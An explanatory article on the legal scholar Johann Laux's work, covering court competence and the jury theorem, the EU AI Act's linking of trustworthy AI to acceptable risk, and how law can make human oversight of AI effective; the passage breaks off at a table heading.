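# Johann Laux on trustworthy AI, acceptable risk and human oversight in EU law

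## What does Johann Laux study, and where does his approach come from?

Johann Laux is a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. He studies how law should design the institutions that control new technologies, especially artificial intelligence. In his best-known article, he and his Oxford colleagues Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as trustworthy once experts judge its risks acceptable.

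Laux studied law at Hamburg, politics at the London School of Economics and philosophy at King's College London. From 2016 to 2018 he was a visiting doctoral researcher at Berkeley, according to the Jean Monnet Program's profile *Johann Laux*, and in 2019 he held a fellowship at New York University. He also spent time in the offices of two Advocates General (lawyers who advise the judges on how to decide a case) at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which became the subject of his doctorate. The Oxford Internet Institute now lists him as Departmental Research Lecturer in AI, Government & Policy. He leads its project Emerging Laws of Oversight, on how law can make human supervision of automated decisions effective.

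### The AI Act in outline

Much of his recent work concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and permits high-risk systems subject to heavy duties. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry only disclosure duties, and most of the rest carry few duties or none. General-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have their own rules.

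An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, and medical devices as an example of a product. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer, who uses the system, has lighter duties.

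Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements. Most providers of stand-alone systems carry out the check themselves. Among those systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently require a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated to carry out assessments. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to have complied.

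None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but in July 2026 the EU's lawmakers adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the Commission had proposed in 2025. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The lawmakers delayed them on the grounds that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. A type of system lawfully on the market before its date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, so long as its design does not change significantly. The delay does not cover a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,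 a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The dates of Laux's publications matter because the law changed while he was writing. The article on trustworthiness, his 2023 article on human oversight and "institutionalised distrust", and his article with Wachter and Mittelstadt on standards all discuss the AI Act as a proposal. His later work on automation bias, with the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, deals with the adopted text.

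### Judging the court instead of the judge

Laux's habit of asking who decides, how well, and compared with whom comes from his doctoral thesis, which Hamburg accepted in 2018, and predates his interest in AI. The book version, *Public Epistemic Authority* (Laux, 2022; "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"), disputes an assumption he thinks still dominates legal thinking, that a court is as competent as its judges. He thinks this overestimates individual judges, who have to settle highly technical disputes with only legal training, and underestimates courts, because people who pool their judgments can be more accurate than any of them alone. He later brought this interest in group decisions to his work on AI oversight.

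Laux describes a court's job as determining reliably and correctly whether someone has broken the law. Parliaments, agencies and other courts often have a view on the same question. A court's entitlement to overrule them rests partly on its judges, as a group, being more likely to be right. If the judges are less likely to be right, the court has less authority than its formal powers suggest.

Laux separates three senses in which people call an institution legitimate. In the moral sense, it has a right to rule, and its subjects may have a duty to obey. In the factual sense, the public believes it has that right. In the institutional sense, it is competent at the job it exists to do. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not another. For example, a popular court may be bad at handling scientific evidence, while a panel of excellent chemists has no right to govern despite its competence.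 Laux thinks scholars have written a great deal about the moral and factual senses but have treated competence as a side issue, discussed under judicial appointments or rules of evidence.

He does not want to derive a right to rule from competence, because that would lead to rule by experts. Laux (2019) therefore draws on the political philosopher David Estlund in *Public Epistemic Authority*, a working paper with the same main title that applies the argument to international courts. Estlund holds that a form of government is legitimate only if all reasonable points of view can accept its justification and it is better at choosing just policies than both chance and the alternatives. This gives a democrat a moral reason to care about correct decisions, and Laux can then ask separately which institution is most likely to make them.

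In the book he puts the Court of Justice through three tests:

- The conceptual test concerns the Court's role. Laux classifies its jurisdiction, then examines how it interprets law, weighs competing interests and establishes facts.
- The behavioural test concerns the people at the Court, and whether biases or bad incentives distort their judgment.
- The comparative test concerns design. It sets the Court's potential for accuracy against that of other institutions, or of the same court organised differently.

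The working paper has only the behavioural and comparative tests. They depend on each other because the comparison relies on two mathematical results about groups, and both fail if a group's members share the same biases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the older result in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member judges independently and is right with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy falls as the group grows.

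Three judges make an easy illustration. Say each is right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. The same sum for other cases, using three bench sizes found at the Court of Justice, gives these illustrative figures:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
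|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |

Laux concludes from this that a majority of the European Parliament can be more reliable on some question than a majority of the Court's fifteen-judge Grand Chamber, even if the Parliament's average member is a worse judge of that question. The Parliament had 751 members when he wrote, and he argues that its size can make up for their lower average reliability, provided they still do better than chance.

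That condition is too weak for the comparison he makes. His own figure of 70 per cent for each judge gives the Grand Chamber a 95 per cent chance of being right. If each member of parliament is right 51 per cent of the time, a majority vote of all 751 is right only about 71 per cent of the time. The Parliament matches the Grand Chamber when each member is right roughly 53 per cent of the time. So the argument can still hold, but it depends on a difference of two percentage points in a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

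Even this assumes that judges form their opinions independently, which most people doubt. Judges have similar training, read the same file and listen to one another. Laux takes from the political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann the extreme case in which everyone follows a single opinion leader. If the leader is right 60 per cent of the time, so is the group, whatever its size. In Goodin and Spiekermann's more realistic version of the theorem, judges see only the evidence, not the truth itself, so a growing group converges on what the best possible reader of that evidence would conclude. If the evidence is misleading, a large bench will be confident in the wrong answer.

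The theorem also requires that the question have two possible answers and that the group decide by majority vote rather than by negotiating a consensus. Some critics, including Estlund, doubt that people do better than a coin toss on hard public questions. Laux is aware of these limits, but he assumes for the sake of argument that the theorem applies to real institutions and uses it to describe what a group could achieve under ideal conditions.

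### When diversity beats ability

His other mathematical tool is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. According to the theorem, a random group of reasonably able problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones under certain conditions. The best solvers tend to approach problems in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. A weaker solver with a different approach may be able to make progress from there.

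If the theorem holds, a court needs its next member to bring a way of thinking that the bench lacks. A selection panel that ranks candidates one by one will instead keep choosing people with the same strengths.

The claim that diverse groups outperform groups of the best performers may or may not hold for courts. For it to hold, the members must all be competent, and none can already have the perfect answer. They also need a common goal, but judges on constitutional courts may disagree about basic values. Laux concedes that in a chamber as small as three or five, the best performers will probably beat the most diverse ones, unless the best are all very alike. He also has to use nationality and profession as stand-ins for how people think, though a lawyer and an economist might approach a case in the same way. He accepts that this needs empirical study.

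### What would change at the Court of Justice

In the working paper, Laux turns these ideas into fairly concrete advice, using the Court of Justice as his main example. Each member state nominates its own judges, and since 2010 a panel of senior jurists has vetted the nominees. By early 2018 it had rejected 14 of 73 first-time candidates. But the panel assesses each person separately and expressly disregards the composition of the bench, which for Laux is what matters. He defends the rule of one judge per country because it brings different legal traditions together, though critics see it as an obstacle to hiring the best.

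That diversity may be more limited than it looks. Judges rely heavily on their legal secretaries, who sometimes draft the judgments. The legal scholar Angela Zhang collected secretaries' backgrounds from LinkedIn and found that 79 per cent at the Court of Justice, and 83 per cent at the General Court below it, had studied law in France, Belgium or Luxembourg. LinkedIn is an incomplete source, as Laux notes, and probably misses people who stayed in public service. He still suspects that the Court's working language, French, explains much of the pattern, and suggests switching to English.

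He also favours putting non-lawyers on the bench. He follows the American constitutional scholar Adrian Vermeule, who argued that on the nine-member US Supreme Court, the first non-lawyer would probably add more than the ninth lawyer does. Marc Jaeger, then president of the General Court, had objected to any requirement of special expertise and wondered whether the bench should include plumbers too. Laux concedes the point about plumbers but replies that one judge with serious training in statistics would help with both natural and social science and would hardly make the bench less diverse. Without a treaty change, he suggests, each judge could hire one secretary with a scientific education, and the judge whose secretary knows the relevant field would take the lead on the case.

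He is more hesitant about court-appointed experts. Judges who simply adopt an expert's view are only as reliable as the expert. He borrows an example in which 101 independent people, each right 55 per cent of the time, are right 84 per cent of the time when they vote, and so should not defer to an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time. But the Court of Justice always assigns far fewer than 101 judges to a case. Fifteen such judges would be right 65 per cent of the time by voting, and would do better to follow the expert. Laux says that small chambers gain most from expert advice. He found that three-judge chambers had made 12 of the 21 appointments he counted, but this proves little because they also hear most of the General Court's cases.

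These proposals come from the working paper. In the book, Laux examines the same questions for the Court of Justice at greater length and also discusses whether its judges should be able to publish dissents. He treats the appointment of non-lawyers and the greater use of experts as open questions. In his earlier outline of the project, he wrote that he would discuss such reforms but might not endorse them.

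### Three principles for judges

Judges can change how they reason without anyone's approval, while changing a court's design usually requires amending a treaty. Laux therefore ends the book with three principles for judges: democratic restraint, technocratic deference and judicial activism. Laux sets out three closely related principles in the working paper, plus a fourth on deference between courts.

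In the working paper, Laux argues on democratic grounds that the Court should not overturn legislation unless it is at least as reliable on the question as the European Parliament. His model is *Afton Chemical*, a 2010 case in which a manufacturer challenged EU limits on a metallic fuel additive. The science was unsettled, and the only studies came from car makers and producers of the additive. The Court accepted the lawmakers' assessment of the risk rather than making its own. Laux approves, though he admits that the judges may have had other reasons for doing so. He also accepts that a court may be the more reliable body where a minority's fundamental rights are at stake.

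Deference to expert agencies raises the opposite worry. The Commission's economists know more about markets than judges do, so a judge who cared only about accuracy would never overrule them, and judicial review would place no real limit on their decisions. Laux therefore concludes that accuracy alone cannot settle when judges should defer. He suggests procedural limits, such as allowing deference only when a large majority of the bench supports it.

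Laux uses "activism" neutrally to mean that a court gives the first answer to a question no one else has settled. He thinks a court may do this if it is at least as reliable as the body that would normally decide. He thinks *Google Spain* (2014) fails this standard. In that case, the Court created what people now call the right to be forgotten by weighing a man's privacy against Google's business interests and the public's interest in finding information. Laux sees no reason to think judges were better placed than the legislature to strike that balance.

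His fourth principle, on deference between courts, is the weakest. Following precedent lets a court draw on the wisdom of many earlier judges only if those judges reached their views independently. If they were also following precedent, their agreement may reflect the independent thought of only one or two. Laux would therefore endorse deference only to a court whose judges had mostly thought for themselves, and he doubts that the European Court of Human Rights, the obvious candidate, meets this condition.

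### Can anyone tell when a court is right?

In the book, Laux defends accuracy as a benchmark against four objections, which concern epistemology, the identifiability of right answers, method and unintended consequences. The objection about identifiability is the most natural, because measuring how often a court is right requires knowing the right answers, and the usual way to find out whether a judgment was correct is to ask another court.

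In the working paper, he replies that he does not need to know the answers. The mathematical models show which features help a group get closer to the truth, whatever it is, and designers can build those features in. Some errors also become apparent later, for example when new evidence emerges. Disputes that are partly about values often depend on facts too. The precautionary principle expresses a commitment to protecting people from harm, but whether it applies depends on how much scientists know about the substance in question.

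This is persuasive as a guide to design, because an institution can reduce shared bias without knowing which of its past decisions were mistaken. It is much less persuasive as a way to rank institutions, because the ranking depends on how accurate individual members are, and no one can estimate that without questions whose answers are already known. This gap is serious because the jury theorem's implications reverse when members' accuracy falls below 50 per cent. Laux partly acknowledges the problem. He writes that judges could make only "fairly crude assessments" of reliability, and that he aims to give them grounds for trusting parliaments, not a formula for deciding cases. He adds that such trust presupposes a reasonably healthy democracy.

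## Does the AI Act confuse trustworthy AI with acceptable risk?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Act confuses trustworthy AI with acceptable risk. They ask who makes the judgement about AI and what qualifies them to make it, as Laux had asked about courts. Their article covers only AI in public institutions. People often cannot avoid public services and have to pay for them anyway, so a government that introduces AI owes them a justification.

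Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone or something despite risk and uncertainty, and trustworthiness is whatever justifies that trust. Either can exist without the other, since people can trust a fraudster or distrust an honest official. Distrusting someone with good credentials can even be reasonable. The philosopher Naomi Scheman gives the example of groups that have long suffered discrimination, who may have reason to doubt signals that everyone else accepts.

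Some philosophers think AI can only be relied on, not trusted, because it has no intentions. Laux and his co-authors set that debate aside because the policy they examine assumes that people can trust AI.

### How trustworthiness became a question of risk

The European Commission wants people to trust AI so that they will use it. In a 2020 White Paper it called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". People cannot trust AI just because they are told to, so the Commission planned to make AI trustworthy by law and hoped that people would then trust it.

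An expert group advising the Commission had already defined trustworthy AI, in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, as lawful, ethical and robust. The group set seven requirements:

- people can control and oversee the system
- it is technically sound and safe
- it protects privacy and handles data properly
- its workings are open to view
- it treats people fairly and does not discriminate
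- it is good for society and the environment
- someone answers for its effects

None of these mentions acceptable risk. But in their practical advice, the guidelines repeatedly tell developers to look for what is unacceptable. Developers should prevent "unacceptable harm", for example, and check whether their system makes an unacceptable number of wrong predictions. If two ethical principles conflict and no acceptable trade-off exists, they should not proceed.

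The Commission built its 2021 proposal around the same threshold. The proposal would ban practices that posed unacceptable risks. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements meant to prevent unacceptable risks, and any remaining risk would have to be acceptable. A conformity assessment before sale would ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Laux and colleagues conclude that the Commission had come to understand a trustworthy system as one whose risks are acceptable.

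Deciding which risks are acceptable takes a value judgement as well as technical knowledge. Under the proposal, developers would mostly make that judgement about their own products, and a notified body would sometimes check it. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and authorities, but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about.

Laux and his co-authors think an institution has to keep earning trustworthiness through repeated controls, communication and accountability. On that view, it makes no sense to label a complex AI system trustworthy before anyone has used it.

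### Does trust make risks acceptable, or the other way round?

In surveys, people who trust the institutions managing a risk also tend to find the risk acceptable. Researchers who studied this link for genetically modified food and other food technologies could not determine whether trust causes acceptance or the reverse.

If trust comes first, people accept a risk because they trust whoever regulates it. The AI Act could then reassure only those who already trust the Act and the bodies that apply it. If acceptance comes first, people trust the regulator because they already find the technology tolerable. Trust would then depend on how AI turns out in practice and how people feel about it in general, which a certificate can do little to change. In both cases the public's view of the risk matters, but the Act relies on the experts' view.

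This is part of an older dispute about who should regulate risk. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known defender of the expert-led approach, argues that laypeople and politicians regularly misjudge the costs and benefits of new technologies, so experts should assess them. Supporters of a participatory approach reply that people who know less about a technology should not have less say over it. Laux had made a similar point about courts when he rejected the idea that competence gives someone a right to rule.

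Laux and his co-authors place the Act mostly on the expert-led side and prefer more participation, but they do not work out what form that participation should take. The Regulatory Review's summary of their article, *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, credits them with proposing to put laypeople on a risk-assessment board, but the article does not propose this.

### What the research on public trust found

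To find out what might create justified trust, the three searched two research databases in April 2022 for papers on AI, the public sector and trust, and found 541. They narrowed these to 109 by checking titles, keywords and abstracts, then to 71 by reading the full texts. Of the 71, 38 were normative, arguing about what ought to make AI trustworthy, and 33 were empirical. They then closely analysed the 13 normative and nine empirical papers that treated citizens' trust in public institutions as the thing to be explained.

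The normative papers most often call for accountability, a broad term covering bias checks, explanations, rights to challenge a decision and an independent ombudsman. Several also recommend involving citizens in developing AI or asking for their informed consent. But consent means little when a welfare office offers no alternative to its AI system.

Transparency builds trust less reliably than its supporters hope. When the UK required detailed annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists seems only to have grown. Laux and his co-authors still favour transparency, because without it nobody can work out who is responsible for a decision. They also warn against concluding that secrecy would produce trust.

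The empirical papers report conflicting findings on whether people dislike taking advice from machines. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward tested this with forecasts of geopolitical events and criminal reoffending. Their respondents gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, even an expert's. Experts gained influence when they had consulted an algorithm, and respondents still wanted a trained human involved. The algorithm's transparency made little difference.

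Yalcin and colleagues found the opposite for judges. In their experiment, US residents rated human and algorithmic judges on trustworthiness, fairness, lack of bias and predictability. They accepted that an algorithm might be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted it less and were less willing to take a case to court if it would be the judge. Emotional complexity in a case lowered trust in both kinds of judge, while technical complexity lowered trust only in the human one. The two sets of results may be compatible, since people can welcome a machine's advice without wanting it to decide their case.

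Aoki asked people in Japan about care plans for nursing-care users. More of them trusted an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI when told that a human remained in the decision loop. Laux and his co-authors say the empirical literature gives "ample support" to keeping humans involved, but among the nine papers, that support comes mainly from Aoki and Kennedy's team. None of the nine examined informed consent.

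The authors also state, wrongly, that no study in their empirical sample had participants from the EU. One of the nine studies is a 2016 article by Cat Drew on a public dialogue about the British government's use of data science. According to the Ipsos MORI research behind the article, *Public dialogue on the ethics of data science in government* (2016), the dialogue involved workshops with 88 people in four English towns and cities and a survey of 2,003 people across Great Britain. The survey ran in February and March 2016, almost four years before the UK left the EU.

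The mistake only slightly weakens the broader point. The British respondents answered questions about data science, a wider and vaguer subject than AI, and the UK had left the EU by the time the article appeared. The sample still contained no evidence about people now living under the AI Act.

In fact, the British findings help the paper's case. In the survey, 47 per cent were comfortable with government exploring new uses of data science, while 31 per cent thought it should not, because of the risks to privacy. Workshop participants considered risk only after asking whether they supported the policy and whether data science added anything, and many dismissed a project outright if it failed at that stage. They then weighed privacy, effectiveness and the consequences of error. They also had no fixed red lines. For example, they were more willing to accept the use of individuals' data for personalised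 careers advice than for improving public transport.

Ipsos MORI also found that high standards of governance would increase trust in how government used data science without changing which uses people considered acceptable. This suggests that trust and acceptability can change independently, which is a problem for a law meant to increase trust by certifying that risks are acceptable.

### Four problems, and a welfare office

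Laux and his co-authors draw four problems for the Act from their review. The simplest is that nobody knows enough about what causes trust. The existing evidence suggests that the causes vary between services. In another Japanese study, Aoki found that people trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste. The proposal would have classed neither use as high-risk. A general law can hardly follow such differences, so Laux and his co-authors see it as only a first step.

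People's trust in an AI system may also not match its trustworthiness. Imagine a welfare office that uses an AI system to decide who is eligible for a benefit. Of 10,000 eligible claimants, caseworkers used to reject 400 by mistake. The system rejects 200, spread evenly across the city. The provider judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the system passes its assessment. But the city once used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud in its poorest district, as Dutch authorities did in marginalised neighbourhoods, so people there stop applying. They have reason to be suspicious, even though the system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. The office loses their trust, and some of them go without money they are owed.

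In the reverse case, the system again rejects 200 eligible people, but 150 of them live in the poorest district, which has only 1,000 eligible claimants. The error rate there is 15 per cent, against about 0.6 per cent elsewhere. The provider missed this because it tested only the city-wide average. Claimants trust the system because it is certified and makes half as many mistakes as before. They may even be slower to object than if a caseworker had treated them this way. Laux and his co-authors cite research by Bigman and colleagues showing that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less outrage than discrimination by a person.

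The third problem is psychological. If the office tells claimants that a caseworker approves every decision, they may be reassured even if the caseworker approves them all without reading them. A provider or an office can therefore raise trust without improving the system. The authors argue that the EU also blurs the difference between deserving trust and having it by calling AI trustworthy in law.

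The reoffending study suggests that participation would not solve this by itself. Its respondents minded more when an algorithm wrongly cleared someone who went on to offend than when it wrongly predicted a crime. But in many criminal justice systems, punishing an innocent person is considered worse than letting a guilty one go. A regulator that simply followed public opinion might make the law less fair.

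The last problem is the need for impartial intermediaries. Claimants cannot check a risk file, but they can notice whether the developer let an outsider examine it. Laux and his co-authors suspect that this may affect public trust more than the risk judgement itself. Outside review works only if the reviewer is independent, and the proposal let developers choose and pay their notified body. Someone also has to use the procedures for holding an office to account, because a complaints procedure gives no reason for trust if nobody uses it.

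### Is risk only a proxy?

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, deny that the Act confuses trustworthy AI with acceptable risk. Writing about healthcare, they start from the fact that nobody can personally check everything they depend on. A patient relies on doctors and hospitals, who rely on manufacturers and regulators. Trust makes this division of labour possible, and in their view the Act organises it for AI.

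Ho and Caals take the idea of "proxies of trustworthiness" from health research ethics. These are the practical steps people take to show they deserve trust. A researcher asks for consent, protects participants' identities and is open about the work. Similarly, the provider of a high-risk AI system manages its risks, documents the system and attaches the CE marking, the label for products that meet EU rules. The level of risk determines how many such steps the law requires. Ho and Caals therefore see acceptable risk as a way to match safeguards to systems, and leave the meaning of trustworthiness to the seven principles of the 2019 guidelines, which the adopted Act names in its recitals.

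They also set aside what they call a narrow reading, which considers trust and trustworthiness separately. Following the philosopher J. Adam Carter, they treat trusting and responding to trust as two halves of one act of cooperation. Each half can succeed or fail, and each can show competence or merely luck. On this view, trustworthiness belongs to the whole arrangement of providers, deployers and regulators, and the law is meant to create conditions in which people can reasonably trust, not to engineer trust.

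The wording of the Act gives them some support. The proposal required a conformity assessment to ensure trustworthiness, so the assessment is a means to trustworthiness and not a definition of it. Acceptable risk is also only one of several tests, since a high-risk system needs suitable data and human oversight too. And the European Commission's *Article 9*, its online copy of the adopted rule on risk management, describes "a continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life, with regular reviews and data gathered after sale. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the Act treats trustworthiness as settled on the day of sale.

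So the claim that the Act equates the two concepts is too strong. The practical worry behind it is harder to dismiss, because a proxy is useful only while it tracks what it stands for. Ho and Caals themselves describe a hospital whose procedures are complete and up to date but which patients may not trust, because they doubt that the staff care about them or will follow the procedures. The welfare office has the same difficulty. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the risk that an office will ignore appeals is not of that kind. Ho and Caals also accept that the standard proxies will not be enough when companies test AI under a regulator's supervision or in real-world conditions, where those involved have to negotiate new ones.

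Later writers have mostly criticised the Act on similar grounds to Laux. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, notes that trust in healthcare depends on personal relationships and perceived intentions, and critics say a focus on reducing risk neglects these. Solaiman proposes a Bill of Rights for AI in healthcare. Richards et al., in *Beyond Digital Pessimism*, object that EU digital law concentrates on preventing bad events. They would add duties of honesty, protection and loyalty. The duty of loyalty would require companies to put consumers' interests before their own.

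*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* is closer to Ho and Caals. It interprets the Act's treatment of leftover risk using the legal principle of proportionality, which calls for stricter controls on severe risks. This makes the threshold for acceptable risk less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide how severe a risk is.

A short essay, *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), notes that the adopted Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust, whether in people or in institutions. This supports Ho and Caals's argument, since a law with no such goal is not openly trying to engineer trust. It also means that the Act has no stated measure of whether it has earned trust.

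### What changed in the final Act

Article 9 still requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" without saying by whom, which is the feature of the rule that Laux and his co-authors disliked most. In practice, the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system. Providers must consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but the article does not require them to ask anyone from those groups.

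The adopted AI Act gives people affected by AI more of a role than the proposal did. Ho and Caals report that Article 85 lets these people complain to the national regulator and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of individual decisions. For the welfare claimant, a useful explanation might be that the claim would have succeeded if the recorded income had been €50 lower. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already argued for explanations of this kind, which let people challenge a decision without understanding the software. These rights address part of the criticism about accountability, but they help only after the system has made its decision.

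Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. The welfare office knows its claimants better than the provider does, but it would be assessing a system it wants to use. At EU level, the Act creates an advisory forum with members from industry, start-ups, civil society and universities. The forum lets organisations participate, but it gives an individual claimant no say over whether a particular risk is acceptable.

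The 2026 amendments moved slightly the other way. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union explains in the recitals that they now need only take measures to support that knowledge. Several papers in the 2023 review had treated officials' understanding of data as one condition of accountability.

The strongest remaining criticism is therefore about who decides which risks are acceptable. The Act still leaves the first judgement to people with an interest in the answer, and it gives those who bear the risk no part in it. It is unclear whether this will undermine the trust the EU wants, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

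## Can people oversee AI effectively, and what should the law require?

The AI Act relies on people to catch the risks that remain after a provider has designed and checked a high-risk system. *Article 14* of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or tells the deployer which ones to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

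Neither article gives a measure of effectiveness. If a caseworker at the welfare office catches one wrongful rejection in five, the text doesn't show whether that is enough. Laux (2023) made this complaint about the proposal in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, and it still applies. He accepts that a law covering so many uses can hardly be more specific. He asks how to design oversight that works even though overseers are fallible.

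### Two kinds of overseer, two ways to fail

Laux classifies overseers by whether they can affect the system's initial decision. A doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's diagnosis is a first-degree overseer, because the decision depends partly on the doctor's judgement. An auditor who checks the logs, or an official who hears an appeal, is a second-degree overseer, who can only correct a decision after it has been made. Meta has both kinds. Its moderators decide whether some flagged posts stay up, and its Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

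Fully automated systems are harder to classify. A bank's system blocks a card payment before anyone looks at it, but the developers chose the fraud score that triggers the block, and that choice affects every payment. Laux would therefore give developers some oversight duties, decided case by case, especially if a system keeps changing and its user can do little except press a stop button.

Laux left open whether Article 14 also covers review after the fact. The European Parliament had wanted high-risk systems to allow a thorough investigation after an incident, but the adopted article omits this and refers only to the period of use. Later review therefore depends mainly on other parts of the Act, such as conformity assessment and the right to complain.

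Both kinds of overseer can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A doctor may lack the skill to recognise a bad diagnosis, or have the skill but no time to check. An auditor may not know enough statistics to find a bias, or may find one but keep quiet in the hope of another contract.

People can oversee an algorithm badly by trusting it too much or too little. Some reject its advice even after seeing that it is more accurate, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux cites Logg and colleagues, who found that laypeople follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Laux infers that untrained overseers are more likely to trust the machine too much, and experts to trust themselves too much.

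### Institutionalised distrust

Laux takes his remedy from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka described a "paradox of democracy", in which people can trust their government because its rules assume officials may not deserve trust. Elections remove bad rulers, courts hear complaints, and the separation of powers stops any one office from controlling everything. The criminologist John Braithwaite gives the example of juries, which have twelve members instead of one partly because some may be corrupt. Sztompka listed at least twelve principles for building distrust into institutions, and Laux condenses them into six for AI oversight, mainly with public bodies in mind.

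**Justification** requires a public body using AI to show that its overseers can do their job. Laux builds on a proposal by Ben Green, an American scholar who studies how governments use algorithms. Green wants agencies to justify each system in a written report, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to run experiments if no such evidence exists. Laux largely agrees, but he thinks oversight will be easier to justify for safety than for fairness. Everyone wants fewer deaths, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, and an official report could make the answer look more certain than it is.

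**Periodical mandates** are limited terms for auditors. An auditor who will soon be replaced has less reason to please the developer. But the successor has to learn the system from the beginning, so rotation protects independence but loses some expertise. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

Collective decisions reduce the power of any one dishonest or careless overseer. A diverse group may also notice more than an individual would, as Laux argued earlier about courts. He is less sure of this second benefit, because groups can polarise or amplify their members' mistakes.

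In **limited competence of institutions**, "competence" has its legal meaning of official powers. Laux wants several review bodies with similar technical ability so that they can check one another, and he thinks competition between them could help. Spreading power this way can conflict with justification, because it is hard to defend moving power away from the most skilled body. Competition is also risky if developers choose and pay their auditors, who may then compete by being lenient.

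**Justiciability and accountability** mean that people can complain, appeal or sue when oversight fails. Laux also considers making overseers liable for deliberate or negligent failures, as doctors often are already. That could backfire. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework Laux co-wrote with psychologists, computer scientists and others, warns that organisations can make individual overseers scapegoats for failures.

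Transparency applies to human oversight as well as the AI. The public should be able to find out whether a person is really involved, whether that person relies on AI, and how well overseers performed in tests. Accountability depends on this, because a claimant can hardly challenge a review without knowing how the office carried it out.

Laux expects the principles to have these effects:

| Principle | Competence, first-degree | Competence, second-degree | Incentives, first-degree | Incentives, second-degree |
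|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Periodical mandates | Not applicable | May harm | Not applicable | Helps |
| Collective decisions | May help | May help | Helps | Helps |
| Limited competence of institutions | Not applicable | May help | Not applicable | Helps |
| Justiciability and accountability | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Transparency | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

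He bases his argument for these effects on theory and existing research and does not test them in the article. He is much more confident about incentives than about competence.

### Would two checkers be better than one?

The AI Act requires a collective decision in one case. When a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, matches someone to a record, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can set this rule aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

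Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm a false match only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Working separately stops the checkers from influencing each other, but both still see the same output from the same system, and automation bias could lead them to make the same mistakes. The pair would then confirm 10 per cent of false matches, as many as one checker would alone.

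Each checker may also be less careful when there are two. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they identified a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. This risk matters less than shared bias. In the illustration, even if each checker became careless enough to confirm 31 per cent of false matches, the pair would still do slightly better than one careful checker, provided their mistakes stayed independent.

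Laux objects that the proposal never explained why biometric matches need two people. He can make sense of the rule as a protection against wrong incentives, since one corrupt official could not act alone. If the aim is competence, he would add a third person, because two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments. The illustration shows why. Suppose that each checker also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true matches, and that all mistakes are independent:

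| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
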